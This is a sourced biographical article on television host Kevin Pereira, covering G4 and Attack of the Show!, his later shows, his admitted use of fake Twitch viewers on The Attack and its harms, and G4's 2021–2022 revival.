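# Kevin Pereira: from G4's Attack of the Show to AI For Humans

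## Early work and the start at G4, to 2005

Kevin Pereira (born December 28, 1982) is an American television host and producer, best known for Attack of the Show!, a live programme about technology, games and internet culture on the cable channel G4. Since April 2023 he has presented AI For Humans, a weekly podcast on AI news and tools, with Gavin Purcell, his former executive producer. The Banff World Media Festival's biography, *Speaker Kevin Pereira*, credits him with two decades of producing, hosting, writing, editing, composing and sound design, but lists no research or engineering.

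Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, reached the general public with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Fast Company Middle East article *‘AI for Humans’ may be the most entertaining way to learn about artificial intelligence*, friends and relatives then kept asking Pereira and Purcell what was going on, and the two decided to explain it to an audience because they knew how to make programmes. Pereira had long practice at showing new technology to people who don't work in it, a skill he learned on television at a channel that hired him as a teenager.

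### Two small cable channels

G4 was the idea of Charles Hirschhorn, who had run the Walt Disney Company's television and animation unit. Before the channel had a launch date, Next TV's *Video Games Network In Play* reported that he had brought in Debra Green, a former senior vice president at E! Entertainment Television, as chief operating officer, and that the founders had asked the cable company Comcast for money. Sources disagreed about whether Comcast had already agreed. By the end of November 2001, Comcast had agreed and announced a 24-hour channel about video games. It expected to invest roughly $150 million over four years, according to Next TV's *Comcast Net To Play In Video Game Arena*, which described the target audience as "young men and teens with money." Game Developer's *Comcast to Launch New Video Game Television Network* (2001) gave the target ages as 18 to 34 for men and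 12 to 17 for teenagers.

The name G4 doesn't stand for anything. Russell Arons, who ran the revived network two decades later, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that somebody had made it up.

In 2001, Comcast and its partner Insight Communications, another cable operator, promised to carry G4 in 7 million homes. The channel launched on April 24, 2002, with a week of Pong matches, but reached only 3 million. G4 hoped to win over other operators with 13 original series and a low licence fee, starting at 5 cents. Next TV's *G4 Aims Originals at Video Game Fans* described the series as lifestyle, talk and personality-driven shows, aimed more at MTV's audience than at TechTV's.

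TechTV was older and more earnest than G4. The computer magazine publisher Ziff-Davis launched it in San Francisco in May 1998 as ZDTV. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen bought a third of it that autumn and the rest by January 2000, and it became TechTV the same year. Its programmes helped viewers fix their computers, reviewed gadgets and reported on the internet. By 2003 about 40 million homes could receive it, but its ratings were around 0.1, or one home in a thousand. An executive familiar with the channel put its operating losses under Allen at $120 million.

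G4 had a wealthy owner in Comcast but reached few homes, while TechTV reached many more and its owner, Allen's company Vulcan, wanted to sell. On March 25, 2004, Comcast announced that it would buy TechTV and merge it into G4, with Hirschhorn in charge of both. According to the announcement, G4 was in 15 million homes, TechTV was in 43 million, and the merged channel would be in 44 million. Nearly every home with G4 already had TechTV, so the merger would nearly triple G4's reach but add almost nothing to TechTV's.

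Comcast did not disclose the price. Insiders told TVWeek that it was just over $290 million, and Next TV's *Comcast's G4 Buys TechTV* repeated a figure of about $300 million. EchoStar took a stake, which TVWeek estimated at 12 percent, in return for carrying the channel on its DISH Network satellite service. TVWeek also pointed out that G4 would now be big enough to get Nielsen audience ratings, which advertisers care about.

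In May 2004, TechTV announced that it would dismiss 285 people in San Francisco, while 80 to 100 could keep working if they moved to Los Angeles. The merged channel opened on May 28 as G4techTV. On February 15, 2005, Hirschhorn cut the name back to G4 and aimed the programming at male gamers aged 12 to 34. G4 kept a few TechTV programmes, including one on which Pereira would become a daily host.

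Comcast owned G4 when the channel launched in 2002, although a widely read profile of Pereira in Fast Company Middle East wrongly credits NBCUniversal with creating it that year. *Comcast To Launch 24-Hour Gaming Television Network* (2002), published by Writers Write a week before the launch, described the channel as Comcast-owned and Hirschhorn as its founder, and Comcast's own 2004 announcement agrees. The error probably arose because G4's first run ended under NBCUniversal, which Comcast did not control until January 2011.

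### Pointless Audio and the move to Los Angeles

At 14, in about 1997, Pereira started an internet audio show called Pointless Audio under the name Captain Immy. It consisted largely of prank phone calls. The gaming sites Planet Quake and ShugaShack hosted it, though Apple TV's *Kevin Pereira*, a short biography, calls it a radio programme. The show later became a video show, Pointless TV, and then a website called LickMySweaty.com.

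When Comcast announced G4, its games channel, ShugaShack (now Shacknews) posted the news under the heading *Gamers TV Network*. Nothing indicates that Pereira heard about G4 that way. Hirschhorn wanted to reach the young men who read game sites, and Pereira had been making jokes for them since he was 14.

He was learning to make films at the same time. He made a short for a video production class at Deer Valley High School in California and then put it on his website. It won three awards at a state student media festival in 2001, and another of his films was recognized there in 2002. He studied film and television production at the Academy of Art University in San Francisco for one semester on a scholarship.

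Pereira also worked for five years as a network administrator at an internet service provider, looking after the machines and connections that kept customers online. If the five years are right, he must have started at about 14 and done the job alongside school, since he was 19 when he joined G4. The job didn't make him an engineer, but it gave him experience with working computer systems. At some point before G4 he worked for a television network, which his biographies don't name.

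In 2002 he moved to Los Angeles and became a production assistant at G4, normally the lowest job on a crew and mostly errands. Pereira told Hankins (2012), in *leetUP*, for The Lamplight Review, that he had arrived knowing nobody. He fetched coffee and snack bars, but he also wrote scripts, edited clip reels and line produced a show, managing its budget and schedule day to day. By his account, he then became a writer, then on-air talent, then associate producer, and by the time of the interview he was executive producer of Attack of the Show!

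This story is easy to believe, although it is Pereira's own and he was in a joking mood when he told it (he also said that he had been at G4 for 37 years). G4 was a new channel with 13 series to fill, and a 19-year-old who could already write, shoot, edit and run a network would have been useful. Pereira learned to make television before he appeared on it very much, which matters for his later career.

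Fast Company Middle East says that Pereira started at G4 as an intern. His own account and the Apple TV biography, which are better sources on this point, both describe him as a production assistant.

Pereira told Hankins that people used to compare the young G4 to early MTV, with a lot of like-minded people making strange and funny things about something they loved. The comparison is somewhat nostalgic, but it also matched G4's business plan. Hirschhorn had MTV in mind as a model from the start, and he expected that game makers would one day supply G4 with programmes as musicians had supplied MTV with videos.

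### From the chat room to The Screen Savers

Pereira's first programme was G4tv.com, a weekly talk show about games that began in May 2002, two weeks after the channel launched. It took its questions and polls from the forums and live chat room on G4's website, and most episodes had a guest from the games industry. Scot Rubin, its original host, had started a web radio show about games in 1996. Pereira handled the live chat and sat in when one of the hosts was away. His earliest on-camera work at G4 therefore involved reading what viewers typed and using it on air, a skill that was unusual for a television presenter in 2002 but has since become common.

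Two more shows followed, Arena and Pulse. Pereira co-hosted Arena, in which teams played action games against each other over a local network while commentators called the match. Pulse was the channel's weekly news programme about games and the companies behind them. Apple TV says he rose from production assistant to "anchor," which presumably refers to his work on Pulse. Hirschhorn wanted G4 to be unusually friendly to advertisers, and the channel offered to sell game companies a place on Pulse for their products. It also sold two-minute commercials that ran as if they were part of a programme. It is unclear how much of this reached Pereira's own segments, but he learned to present technology at a channel that did not clearly separate coverage from advertising.

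The hosting style was loose as well. Francisco (2020), in *G4TV was ahead of its time. Here's how it changed gaming forever*, credits G4 with inventing much of today's games media, and Adam Sessler, who reviewed games on the channel's X-Play, told Francisco that "personality was at the forefront." On this view, G4's hosts prepared the way for game streamers by showing their flaws and making fun of themselves. This account should be discounted somewhat, because Sessler and Pereira were talking to Francisco just before a G4 reunion special in which both appeared. X-Play had also come from TechTV, so G4 can't have all the credit. Francisco also calls G4 the only place on television that took games and technology seriously, which overlooks TechTV in the two years when both channels were on the air. But the description of the hosts fits Pereira well enough, since he had been performing as himself,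 or as Captain Immy, since before he was old enough to drive.

His bigger opportunity came from the merger. The Screen Savers had been on TechTV since the channel's first day in 1998. It aired live from San Francisco, and viewers called in or appeared by webcam with computer problems that the hosts tried to solve. The show also featured product reviews, Windows tips and demonstrations of modified computers. Leo Laporte, its best-known host, left the show in 2004, and Kevin Rose took over. G4 then moved production to Los Angeles, where the first episode aired on September 7. Laporte's longtime co-host Patrick Norton chose to stay in San Francisco, and Alex Albrecht replaced him.

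That arrangement lasted about two months. On November 11 Rose, Albrecht and their colleague Sarah Lane wrote on their blogs that G4 would rebuild the programme around pop culture, the internet and games. Albrecht, executive producer Paul Block and nearly all of the staff, most of whom had come from TechTV, resigned, negotiated their departure or lost their jobs. Dan Huard, who was dismissed, later wrote that many of the "live" viewer calls since the move had been staged.

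The new version started on November 29, 2004, without a studio audience, hosted by Pereira, then 21, and Chi-Lan Lieu. It replaced much of the computer help with a variety format that included technology and games news, product demonstrations, interviews, live music and oddities from the web. The change was a loss for viewers who wanted help with their computers, but it made the job close to ideal for Pereira, since the show now needed a presenter who knew computers and could be funny about them live. Lieu soon left G4. Lane co-hosted briefly before Rose returned as co-host.

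G4 hired Pereira in 2002. He joined The Screen Savers, which had begun on TechTV, only after Comcast had bought TechTV, moved the show to Los Angeles and parted with most of the people who made it. The Apple TV biography lists his work on the programme as "TechTV, 1998-2005," but those are the dates of the programme, which began when he was 15. None of his biographies mentions an earlier job at TechTV, though G4 itself was called G4techTV for almost nine months, from May 2004 to February 2005.

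Sources differ on the dates of his next job for a similar reason. Francisco says he co-hosted Attack of the Show! from 2004, which makes sense only if the rebuilt Screen Savers counts as the same programme, as in most respects it was. In March 2005 Pereira and Rose told viewers that The Screen Savers was ending, and on March 28 they returned as the hosts of Attack of the Show!

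## Attack of the Show!, 2005 to 2012

Just before Attack of the Show! premiered in March 2005, Peter Green, who ran G4's programming, described it as the channel putting its own stamp on The Screen Savers. Umstead reported in *G4 Hits Reset Button* that the show would be live and daily, and more irreverent about technology than its "information-driven" predecessor. Sarah Lane stayed on as a host alongside Pereira and Kevin Rose. G4 put the show at 7 p.m. to lead into its evening schedule.

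In the show's first year, Gavin Purcell, then its supervising producer, told Publishers Weekly that he wanted to widen it from technology to pop culture. The staff were aged 22 to 35, and he thought they should cover what they liked, including comic books. He compared the result to the entertainment channel E!, calling it "a media show for people like us." The show kept some of its earlier computer instruction. Nathan (2012), a longtime viewer, recalled in *My goodbye to Kevin Pereira* that Pereira had taught him to modify a PSP, Sony's handheld console, to run emulators, programs that imitate other machines.

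### How an episode worked

The day started with a morning meeting where segment producers pitched guests. Purcell mainly required that a guest could cope with live television. The broadcast began at 4 p.m. (7 p.m. on the East Coast) in a studio on Wilshire in Los Angeles and lasted about an hour. The hosts moved quickly between short items: viral videos, product reviews, games, interviews and sketches. Many were recurring segments with their own names. "The Feed" was the daily news, "DVDuesday" covered films on disc, and in "Fresh Ink" the stand-up comedian Blair Butler reviewed new comics.

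LAist's *TV Junkie* (2010) reports that one episode that April featured toys Mattel had made for Comic-Con, a review of the iPad, which had gone on sale two days earlier, and a robot battle. Plans for the month also included a special on marijuana culture, a visit to George Lucas's Skywalker Ranch and a segment with co-host Olivia Munn talking about sex from a taco truck. The column's writer, an open fan of the show, had watched a broadcast from inside the studio in January and was impressed by how efficiently the crew worked.

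From January 2006, the show ran four live episodes a week, with a compilation on Fridays. It returned to five live episodes a week in September 2008, then went back to four in March 2009.

The show covered big events at greater length. In the summer of 2005 the crew taped Pereira on the floor of the San Diego Comic-Con for four days, and a year later the show covered the convention live. On June 29, 2007, the day the first iPhone went on sale, it did a special about the phone.

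Pereira told Hankins how the gadget reviews began, and his account best illustrates how the format worked. The show needed somebody to talk about gadgets, and Purcell suggested Chris Hardwick, a comedian who had hosted MTV's dating show Singled Out and was then doing work for Wired magazine. Pereira only vaguely remembered him. The two rehearsed briefly, then went on air and did almost nothing they had rehearsed, laughing most of the way through. Afterwards Purcell came to the studio to ask what Pereira thought, and they agreed to have Hardwick back. The segment became "Gadget Pr0n" (an old internet spelling of "porn"), and by 2010 Hardwick was a regular.

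Pereira told this story while promoting a live event at which Hardwick was about to appear, so he had reason to be generous. Still, it helps explain how the show worked. Purcell booked the guest and left room for the hosts to improvise, and the product was there partly to give two funny people something to talk about. A viewer would learn something about a phone, though probably less than from a written review.

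### Co-hosts, job titles and a disputed credit

Pereira stayed on the show while his co-hosts changed. Rose left on May 27, 2005, two months after the premiere. G4 announced that it would choose his successor from among the viewers and tried out candidates on air for several months, but never chose one. Lane gradually took Rose's place beside Pereira. Lane left in April 2006, as did Brendan Moran, the third host. Munn started on April 10 and stayed until 2010, though she appeared only occasionally in her last months. Stanhope reported in *Olivia Munn* that Munn was moving to an NBC comedy, *Perfect Couples*, and that she had wanted to do such work "forever." Guest hosts filled in until Candace Bailey took the job in January 2011.

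When Hankins called this a revolving door, Pereira objected that the people who left never came back. He joked that he had stayed because nobody else had offered him anything. More seriously, he said he loved the work and his colleagues, despite what he called certain missteps by the company.

Pereira was an executive producer, one of the people in overall charge of content and staff, by February 2012, but he did not say when he got the title. Others had held it before him. Rabe (2007), in *Short Attention Span Theatre*, named Jim Downs as executive producer in June 2007, and Purcell told Digiday's *My Big Break* that he had been the show's executive producer before Jimmy Fallon's manager called him about a job. Purcell left G4 in 2008, and Vincent Rutherford then held the title until 2012. Television programmes often have several executive producers at once, so these accounts can all be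 true, but for at least part of his time on the show Pereira was its best-known face without being in charge of it. Around 2008 he proposed performing the show live on a tour of college towns, but G4 told him it would cost too much.

Sources also disagree about who created the show. The Laugh Factory, a comedy club, calls Pereira its creator in a performer's biography. me.sh's *Gavin Purcell*, an automatically compiled profile, lists Purcell as co-creator and as an executive producer at G4 from March 2002. That date can't be right for this programme, since Purcell was still its supervising producer in the first year. Neither man claimed to have created the show when he described his career to an interviewer. Pereira gave Hankins a list of his jobs that ended with executive producer, and Purcell gave Digiday the same title.

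Reports from 2005 suggest that G4's management decided to remake a programme it had bought, kept the hosts, and gave the new show to a staff that included Downs, who had already been executive producer of The Screen Savers. Pereira and Purcell did not come up with the idea, but they did a great deal to shape what the show became, and "creator" may be a loose way of saying so.

### Advertisers and authenticity

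By 2012 Pereira was using Twitter to support the Occupy protests and to attack the phone company AT&T for deliberately slowing its customers' data connections. When Hankins asked whether he worried about how this might affect the show, Pereira said no. He claimed that Attack of the Show! had always kept its editorial integrity and let nobody dictate what it could say about a product or service. When somebody seemed likely to try, he said, the staff raised the alarm and found a way around the problem without corrupting the work. He added that a job that stopped him from criticising AT&T or a potential celebrity guest would be wrong for him.

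Pereira's answer calls for some caution, because he named no advertiser that had pressured the show and no review that had cost G4 money, and he was still on the channel's payroll. His answer does suggest that pressure came up often enough for the staff to have a routine for it, which fits G4's earlier offer of paid places on Pulse. On the other hand, he kept his job while attacking a large phone company by name and hosting a show that reviewed phones. This is decent evidence that G4 left his personal opinions alone, but weaker evidence that it did the same with the reviews.

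He spent more of the interview on authenticity. For years, he said, people in the media had influenced audiences by talking about things they had no interest in themselves, until the internet and podcasting changed that. He saw Attack of the Show! as one of the few holdouts on cable. Like-minded viewers notice at once when a presenter is faking. Pereira seems to have treated enthusiasm and independence from advertisers as nearly the same thing, but a host can sincerely love a product whose maker is paying the channel.

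### Criticism of the tone and the treatment of women

Some critics found the show bland. GamesRadar+'s *The worst videogame TV shows of the decade* called it "harmless, generic" and said it was for people who like the internet but also want a social life. It also acknowledged that the hosts talked about things the audience cared about, and that Pereira could discuss hiding one's internet address in depth and still seem normal.

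The way the show presented women drew more serious criticism. G4 relied partly on sex to attract its young male audience. The Los Angeles Times' *In Comcast-DirecTV talks over new G4 deal, there’s no playing around* (2010) described Attack of the Show! as a daily look at "gadgets, bizarre lifestyles and fetishes." Munn ate a dangling hot dog on air and jumped into a giant pie dressed as a French maid. She also licked a PlayStation 3 during G4's coverage of the console's launch in 2006.

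Kotaku Australia (2022) concluded that the show and its audience had sometimes treated Munn and Morgan Webb of X-Play as sexual objects, and that the two women were then harassed as "fake gamer girls." Its examples include a music video for the 1,000th episode in 2009, in which a boy lusts after Munn in a game shop. It also describes a 2011 interview on the show, after Munn had left, in which the film director Brett Ratner made sexually demeaning and racist remarks about her to Pereira. The article blames Ratner for the remarks and does not criticize how Pereira handled them.

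Munn described the programme much more positively while she was on it. She told Hudak, in *Olivia Munn Puts Us Under Attack*, that the show was "like Regis & Kelly, but for males 18-34," that she was being herself for the most part, and that the fans understood her. She was promoting the show at the time, so her comments can't be taken as a full answer. Kotaku Australia left open whether she had created the role for herself or had needed to play it to get ahead in a field run by men. G4 conceded the general criticism only in January 2022, when the revived channel publicly backed a presenter who had condemned viewers for objectifying Munn and Webb.

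The console stunt took place in 2006, when Pereira was a host and others ran the programme. He was an executive producer by early 2012, but it is unclear whether he was one at the time of the Ratner interview, so his share of the responsibility is uncertain.

### Departure and cancellation

In the February 2012 interview, Pereira said he had no need to go anywhere else. On May 8, G4 announced that he was leaving, and he told viewers on air, apparently the next day. He said he was leaving to work full-time on his production company, Super Creative, and on leetUP, which he called a "live touring nerd-carnival." Gematsu's *Kevin Pereira to leave Attack of the Show* carried his statement, in which he thanked G4 for a phenomenal career and said nothing bad about it. The leetUP event was scheduled for March 1, between the interview and the announcement, and may have changed his mind.

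G4 celebrated Pereira's exit. GameRevolution's *Kevin Pereira Leaving G4* reported that the channel promised a month-long "Pereira-palooza." His last episode, on May 31, included a film in which he walked down a hallway lined with mannequins in costumes from his ten years there, then dressed the last, bare one in his own suit and tie. He covered the E3 games fair for G4 in June. By contrast, when Adam Sessler left X-Play only weeks before Pereira's exit, his departure involved shouting with NBC executives and an escort from security, according to Francisco.

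The channel was in trouble by then. Rabe had called G4 the fastest-growing television network in 2007, but DirecTV, a satellite service with about 19 million subscribers, dropped it in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *DirecTV drops Comcast's G4 in latest tussle between media giants* (2010) reported that DirecTV thought G4 drew too little interest to justify carrying it, while Comcast insisted that ratings were rising.

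On October 26, 2012, less than five months after Pereira's last episode, G4 cancelled Attack of the Show! and X-Play together. GamesIndustry.biz's *G4 cancels X-Play, Attack of the Show* linked the decision to a plan for a more "upscale, sophisticated" men's channel. In *G4 Cancels All Gaming-Focused Programming*, Celestin-Greer (2012) relayed a different account from an unnamed source who had spoken to VentureBeat. The source said that around January the network had begun measuring the shows against expectations they would probably miss, and that it worried about promoting a hobby that took people away from television. Losing both star hosts can't have helped, but if this account is right, the show was already in decline before Pereira resigned, though there is no sign that he knew. Kotaku Australia (2012) reprinted his Twitter post saying that he had no comment "for now."

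G4's press release, which Engadget's *G4 ending X-Play, Attack of the Show [update]* (2012) published in full, put the show's total at "upwards of 1,700" episodes, and Next TV's *G4 Cancels 'Attack of the Show,' 'X-Play'* (2012) rounded this to 1,700. The figure is plausible, because the show reached its 1,000th episode in July 2009 and four a week after that would add nearly 700. A total of 2,042 also circulates, but it includes the revival of 2021 to 2022. That leaves roughly 300 episodes for the revival's eleven months, which is a lot unless the count also includes its online spin-offs. For the original run, 1,700 is the better number. Pereira hosted most of those episodes, but others filled in when he was away, and the show went on for months without him.

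Bailey and Sara Underwood were the last regular hosts. The final episode aired on January 23, 2013. In its closing scene, Leo Laporte and Patrick Norton, the former hosts of The Screen Savers, sat in a coffee shop as if all of Attack of the Show! had been a dream. They then flew by rocket pack to a skyscraper with the TechTV logo.

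## Television hosting, The Attack and the return to G4, 2012 to 2022

Pereira had several projects under way when he left Attack of the Show! at the end of May 2012. According to Gematsu, he wanted his production company, Super Creative, to make television shows, interactive applications and live events. After ten years of working for one channel, he had to sell his own ideas to sponsors, ticket buyers and other channels.

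### leetUP and The Playlist

Pereira got the idea for the live event leetUP from ten years of going to trade fairs and fan conventions, where he kept seeing the same people and acts. He wanted to put a piece of each event under one roof for a night, and he had bought the web address long before he had a backer. Around October 2011, G4's founder, Charles Hirschhorn, told him that he would like to stage a live event. Pereira told Hankins that when he described his idea, Hirschhorn said it sounded insane and asked whether Pereira wanted to do it.

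They planned the first leetUP with the company iam8bit for March 1, 2012, at Club Nokia in Los Angeles. The event combined podcast panels, music, technology demonstrations, games and costumes, and the guests included the film director Kevin Smith, the actress Felicia Day and Chris Hardwick. The performers appeared for free. Everyone had told Pereira that he wouldn't sell tickets in Los Angeles, and he said that the first event was never about profit. If it went well, the partners planned to take it to cities that seldom got such shows and build a brand that could continue without him as host. Pereira still described leetUP as a touring show when he resigned from G4 in May, but none of his biographies mentions a tour, so the tour probably never happened.

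He scheduled a web series, The Playlist, to launch the same day. Pioneer, which makes DJ equipment, sponsored it. In the first episode, two teams of VJs (performers who mix video live, as DJs mix records) competed in a cage. Before the contest, the VJ Mike Relm explained what VJs do, and each team showed how it made its material. Pereira planned later rounds for drummers, beatboxers and "controllerists," who play music by triggering sounds on electronic controllers. He compared the format to the cooking contest Iron Chef.

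Pereira thought The Playlist belonged on television, and the refusals annoyed him. People he sent it to noticed that it taught viewers what the decks and buttons did, and told him he couldn't call a show educational because "audiences don't wanna learn." They also told him music didn't work on television. He disagreed with both claims and thought that if music had failed there, it was because producers had done it badly.

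Only Pereira's side of these conversations is on record, and a buyer who dislikes a programme may well give a general reason to avoid a personal one. A web series paid for by an equipment maker couldn't settle the argument either, since Pioneer gained from viewers learning about decks even if few people watched. But the complaint shows that Pereira wanted to make a show that explains a new tool and then lets people have fun with it, an idea he came back to with AI For Humans.

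### Writing, podcasting and two hosting jobs

Syfy, a cable channel for science fiction, announced Viral Video Showdown in April 2012, two weeks before G4 announced that Pereira was leaving. He was a writer and producer on the programme but has no credits on it after 2012. In October 2012 he started a podcast called Pointless, named after the prank-call show he had made as a teenager. It began on the podcast network Deathsquad, and he later moved it to Super Creative. It is unclear when he stopped making it.

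Pereira's first regular hosting job after G4 was the quiz show Let's Ask America, which started on seven local television stations owned by the E. W. Scripps Company on September 17, 2012. Scripps wanted to replace Wheel of Fortune and Jeopardy!, which its staff considered too expensive, with its own programmes, on which it would control all the advertising time. Contestants played from home by webcam, which saved Scripps their travel costs. Pereira read out the possible answers before the question, and the players wrote their choices on cards. When two players tied for last place, he named a household object, and the slower to fetch it was eliminated. A winner could bet everything on a final question for up to $50,000, which only one contestant ever won.

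The job suited Pereira, who had spent years talking to viewers through chat rooms and webcams. He hosted two seasons, until the summer of 2014, and does not seem to have explained publicly why he left. The comedian Bill Bellamy then took over, and Scripps cancelled the quiz in March 2015 because of low ratings.

He stayed longer with Hack My Life, a comic how-to series on the cable channel truTV, which he presented with Brooke Van Poppelen from January 2015 to September 2018. They tested household shortcuts, such as lighting a barbecue with a bag of potato chips in place of charcoal, or making an air conditioner from a polystyrene cooler, ice and a small fan. Viewers sent in tricks through the blogging site Tumblr. Pereira had a regular segment on why a trick worked or failed, and another in which he built something useful from ordinary objects. He was not one of the show's five executive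 producers.

Hack My Life ran for four seasons and 62 episodes. That is some evidence that the buyers who had turned down The Playlist were wrong, because a cable channel paid for a show that taught people things. Perhaps the buyers meant that audiences won't sit through a lesson about equipment they don't own.

### The Attack

During the truTV years, Pereira also ran his own show, The Attack, a live talk and variety show on Twitch, the Amazon-owned streaming site that most viewers use to watch others play video games. Super Creative launched it in early 2015, according to TV Technology's *SuperCreative.tv Streams “The Attack” Twitch Channel With Blackmagic Studio Camera 4K*, though some accounts give 2014, which may be when he opened the channel. The show streamed daily at first, with technology and general news, game reviews, giveaways and live play. TV Technology's article is an announcement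 by the maker of the show's cameras, so its description of The Attack as one of Twitch's most popular channels should be treated with caution, but its figure of more than 50,000 followers is specific enough to take seriously.

The Attack's name and content were obvious references to Attack of the Show! The fan-written TV Tropes page *The Attack* describes a segment called "The Pile," in which the hosts made fun of strange internet videos, and another that recommended a streamer each week. Pereira co-hosted at first, then stepped back. Alex Corea became the main host, first with Evanne Friedmann and then with Erin Steeby, who left in late 2017.

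From July 31, 2017, Disney XD also ran a half-hour television version of The Attack every night at 9:30, in a late-evening block of programmes about games. TV Tango's *The Attack* lists Pereira as executive producer and Corea and Steeby as the hosts.

The live audience on Twitch still stayed small, and Pereira later put it in the hundreds. The channel could have 50,000 followers and so few live viewers because following is free and many followers never come back. The live count, which matters more on Twitch, includes only people watching at that moment.

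### Why the viewer count matters

Digiday's *WTF is viewbotting?* explains that Twitch favours streams with high viewer counts on its homepage. Twitch's directories, where people browse for something to watch, favour them too. A stream with a large audience is therefore easy to find, which makes its audience grow, while a show with a few hundred viewers appears far down the page. Sponsors also look at viewer counts.

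Some broadcasters try to get into this loop by view-botting, which means using software to add fake viewers. Twitch forbids it. In *On Artificial Viewers, Followers, and Chat Activity*, a 2016 statement for the company, DiPietro wrote that some broadcasters used bots because they expected the look of popularity to put them on a "fast-track to success." He said Twitch used software to remove false viewers and had staff investigate reports, and he announced a lawsuit against seven of the most active bot sellers. Pereira almost certainly knew about this, since he was running a daily business on the site at the time.

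The rule is hard to enforce because anyone can send bots to a rival's channel to try to get it suspended. A suspicious jump in viewers therefore doesn't prove that the streamer paid for it, and Sherwood News points out that proof is very difficult to get without an admission. Embedded broadcasts are a grey area. Fortune (2023) described streamers who embed their broadcasts on other websites and so pick up tens of thousands of "viewers" who don't know they are watching. Users call this "legal view-botting" to distinguish it from buying fake views.

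In May 2026 Twitch's chief executive argued that viewbots don't help a channel get found. Many streamers and a co-founder of Kick, a rival site, think they do, according to Clownfish TV's *Twitch CEO claims viewbotting won’t help streamers, but creators disagree*.

### The fake viewers and the end of the show

Pereira gave his account to the games site Polygon in an interview published on March 30, 2018, which CinemaBlend's *Why A Twitch Show Resorted To Using View Bots* summarised. He and his team wanted to take on bigger projects or pitch The Attack as a television show, but an audience in the hundreds made either difficult. The show had already been on Disney XD, but presumably that had not led to what they wanted. Pereira said that he became a bit desperate. He turned to view-botting, and the viewer count rose from hundreds to thousands.

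The fake viewers brought the show no real momentum, and people understandably grew suspicious of the sudden jump in viewers. The team broadcast a finale and closed the show around the end of March, and Pereira admitted to the fake viewers.

He said his staff were the reason. "I tried to save jobs, I really did," he said, adding that he hoped he had not done lasting damage to anyone's career. He planned to go more or less off the grid for a while and help the team find other work.

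The motive is plausible. A daily show with a studio and several hosts is expensive, and nothing suggests that he got rich from it. But the only account of his thinking is his own, and protecting the staff is hard to separate from protecting his company, which would also have gained from a larger project. It is also unclear how many of the staff knew. Those who didn't had their work associated with a faked audience, and Pereira's remark about careers suggests that he understood this.

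Advertisers also stood to lose. Matt Barash, an advertising executive, told Digiday that false counts can affect which creators a brand picks and what it pays them before a campaign even starts. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, replied in the same article that the systems that count viewers are separate from those that bill advertisers. That answers the charge that advertisers pay for bots directly, at least as Twitch works now, but it doesn't protect a sponsor who agrees a price with a streamer based on the displayed viewer count. Pereira's inflated figures were meant to impress people who might pay for a bigger show, but it is not known whether he ever quoted them in a pitch, or whether any sponsor paid more because of them.

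Viewbotting also harms other streamers. Places on a ranked page are limited, so a channel that rises on fake viewers pushes honest ones down, and some of those have staff to pay too. Reed Duchscher, whose company manages several of the biggest streamers, wrote in a post quoted by the streaming news site Spilled.gg that "if you're not viewbotting and everyone else is, you're at a disadvantage." This explains why streamers are tempted to bot, but it also implies that botting harms those who don't. Saving jobs makes what Pereira did easier to forgive, but it doesn't answer this objection, because the people harmed were strangers who had no say.

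The episode is also hard to reconcile with what he told Hankins in 2012, when he praised authenticity and said, correctly, that people notice right away when it is missing.

One common account is that Pereira shut the show down after people discovered that he had broken Twitch's rules. Pereira said that Twitch had not removed the show and that he saw it was likely to end and ended it himself. The two accounts are compatible, because suspicion was already growing when the team made the finale. Pereira made the decision under pressure, and might have continued for longer without that suspicion. He deserves some credit for admitting to view-botting, which people can rarely prove without an admission.

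Hack My Life ended that September, which left Pereira without a regular show for the first time in years.

### Back at G4

Comcast announced in July 2020 that it would bring G4 back. The original hosts reunited for a special that November, and on February 12, 2021, the channel confirmed that Pereira would return to Attack of the Show! and Adam Sessler to X-Play. Their best-known co-hosts, Olivia Munn and Morgan Webb, did not return. GamesBeat, a games news site, did not mention The Attack in its coverage of the announcement, although the new G4 would rely heavily on Twitch, with which it had a multiyear deal.

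G4 launched in full in November 2021. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Comcast was betting that streaming and the growing popularity of games would make the channel a hit this time. G4 was available on cable through Comcast's Xfinity service and Verizon Fios, and online on YouTube and Twitch. Attack of the Show! returned on November 18 with Pereira leading a larger cast: Kassem G, Fiona Nova, Gina Darling, Will Neff and the professional wrestler Austin Creed, who performs as Xavier Woods. Its spin-offs included a programme of long interviews and a panel show that took viewers' questions.

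The revival went wrong quickly. The Washington Post interviewed 11 former staff members, who said managers kept changing their minds about G4's purpose. One week managers wanted dozens of live hours on Twitch, and a couple of weeks later they turned away from the platform, which put big productions such as Attack of the Show! at risk. They also changed the measure of success from YouTube views to live Twitch viewers and back. Several of the staff thought cable was the most promising source of revenue because it attracted sponsors such as Pizza Hut and the US Army, but most of the effort went into the online channels. The former staff spoke anonymously and had just lost their jobs, so they were probably somewhat bitter, but their complaints are consistent with one another and with other reports.

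G4 also spent heavily to attract other streamers' viewers. Former employees told the Post that well-known streamers were paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a brief appearance or a "raid," in which a streamer sends an audience to another channel. (Austin Show, a streamer with his own programme on G4, said that most guests got less or nothing.) Twitch allows raids, and the viewers they bring are real people. G4 hoped, much as Pereira had with The Attack, that a high viewer count would lead to a lasting audience, but the plan failed in much the same way. One former employee said the streamers' audiences "rarely even came over."

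G4 ran short of money in 2022. Staff heard that Comcast had set an income goal of $19 million, and a former worker told Epps (2022), in *Comcast axed G4 after it failed to meet a $19M income goal*, that G4 never came close to it. Russell Arons, the channel's president, left in July after an angry staff meeting. Kotaku's *G4TV Hit With Major Layoffs Less Than A Year After Coming Back* reported that G4 laid off 20 to 30 people on September 14. G4 also cancelled that day's *Attack of the Show!* episode. Interviewees told the Post that the layoffs included lead producers on the show.

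Pereira announced his own departure a week later, on the September 21 episode. He told viewers that it had been "in motion for a long while" and that the date had been set many months earlier, before the "whacky events" of recent weeks. According to Kotaku's *Xplay Host Frosk Out At G4 A Week After Layoffs*, he had only meant to help the relaunch get started and then move on.

Some evidence supports his account. Creed took over as host on the same episode, which suggests some preparation, and a source had told Kotaku before the broadcast that Pereira would leave in October. But the show had started a new season only three weeks earlier, an odd time for a planned exit, and the relaunch was plainly struggling. He may have decided to leave months before and found little reason to reconsider as things got worse.

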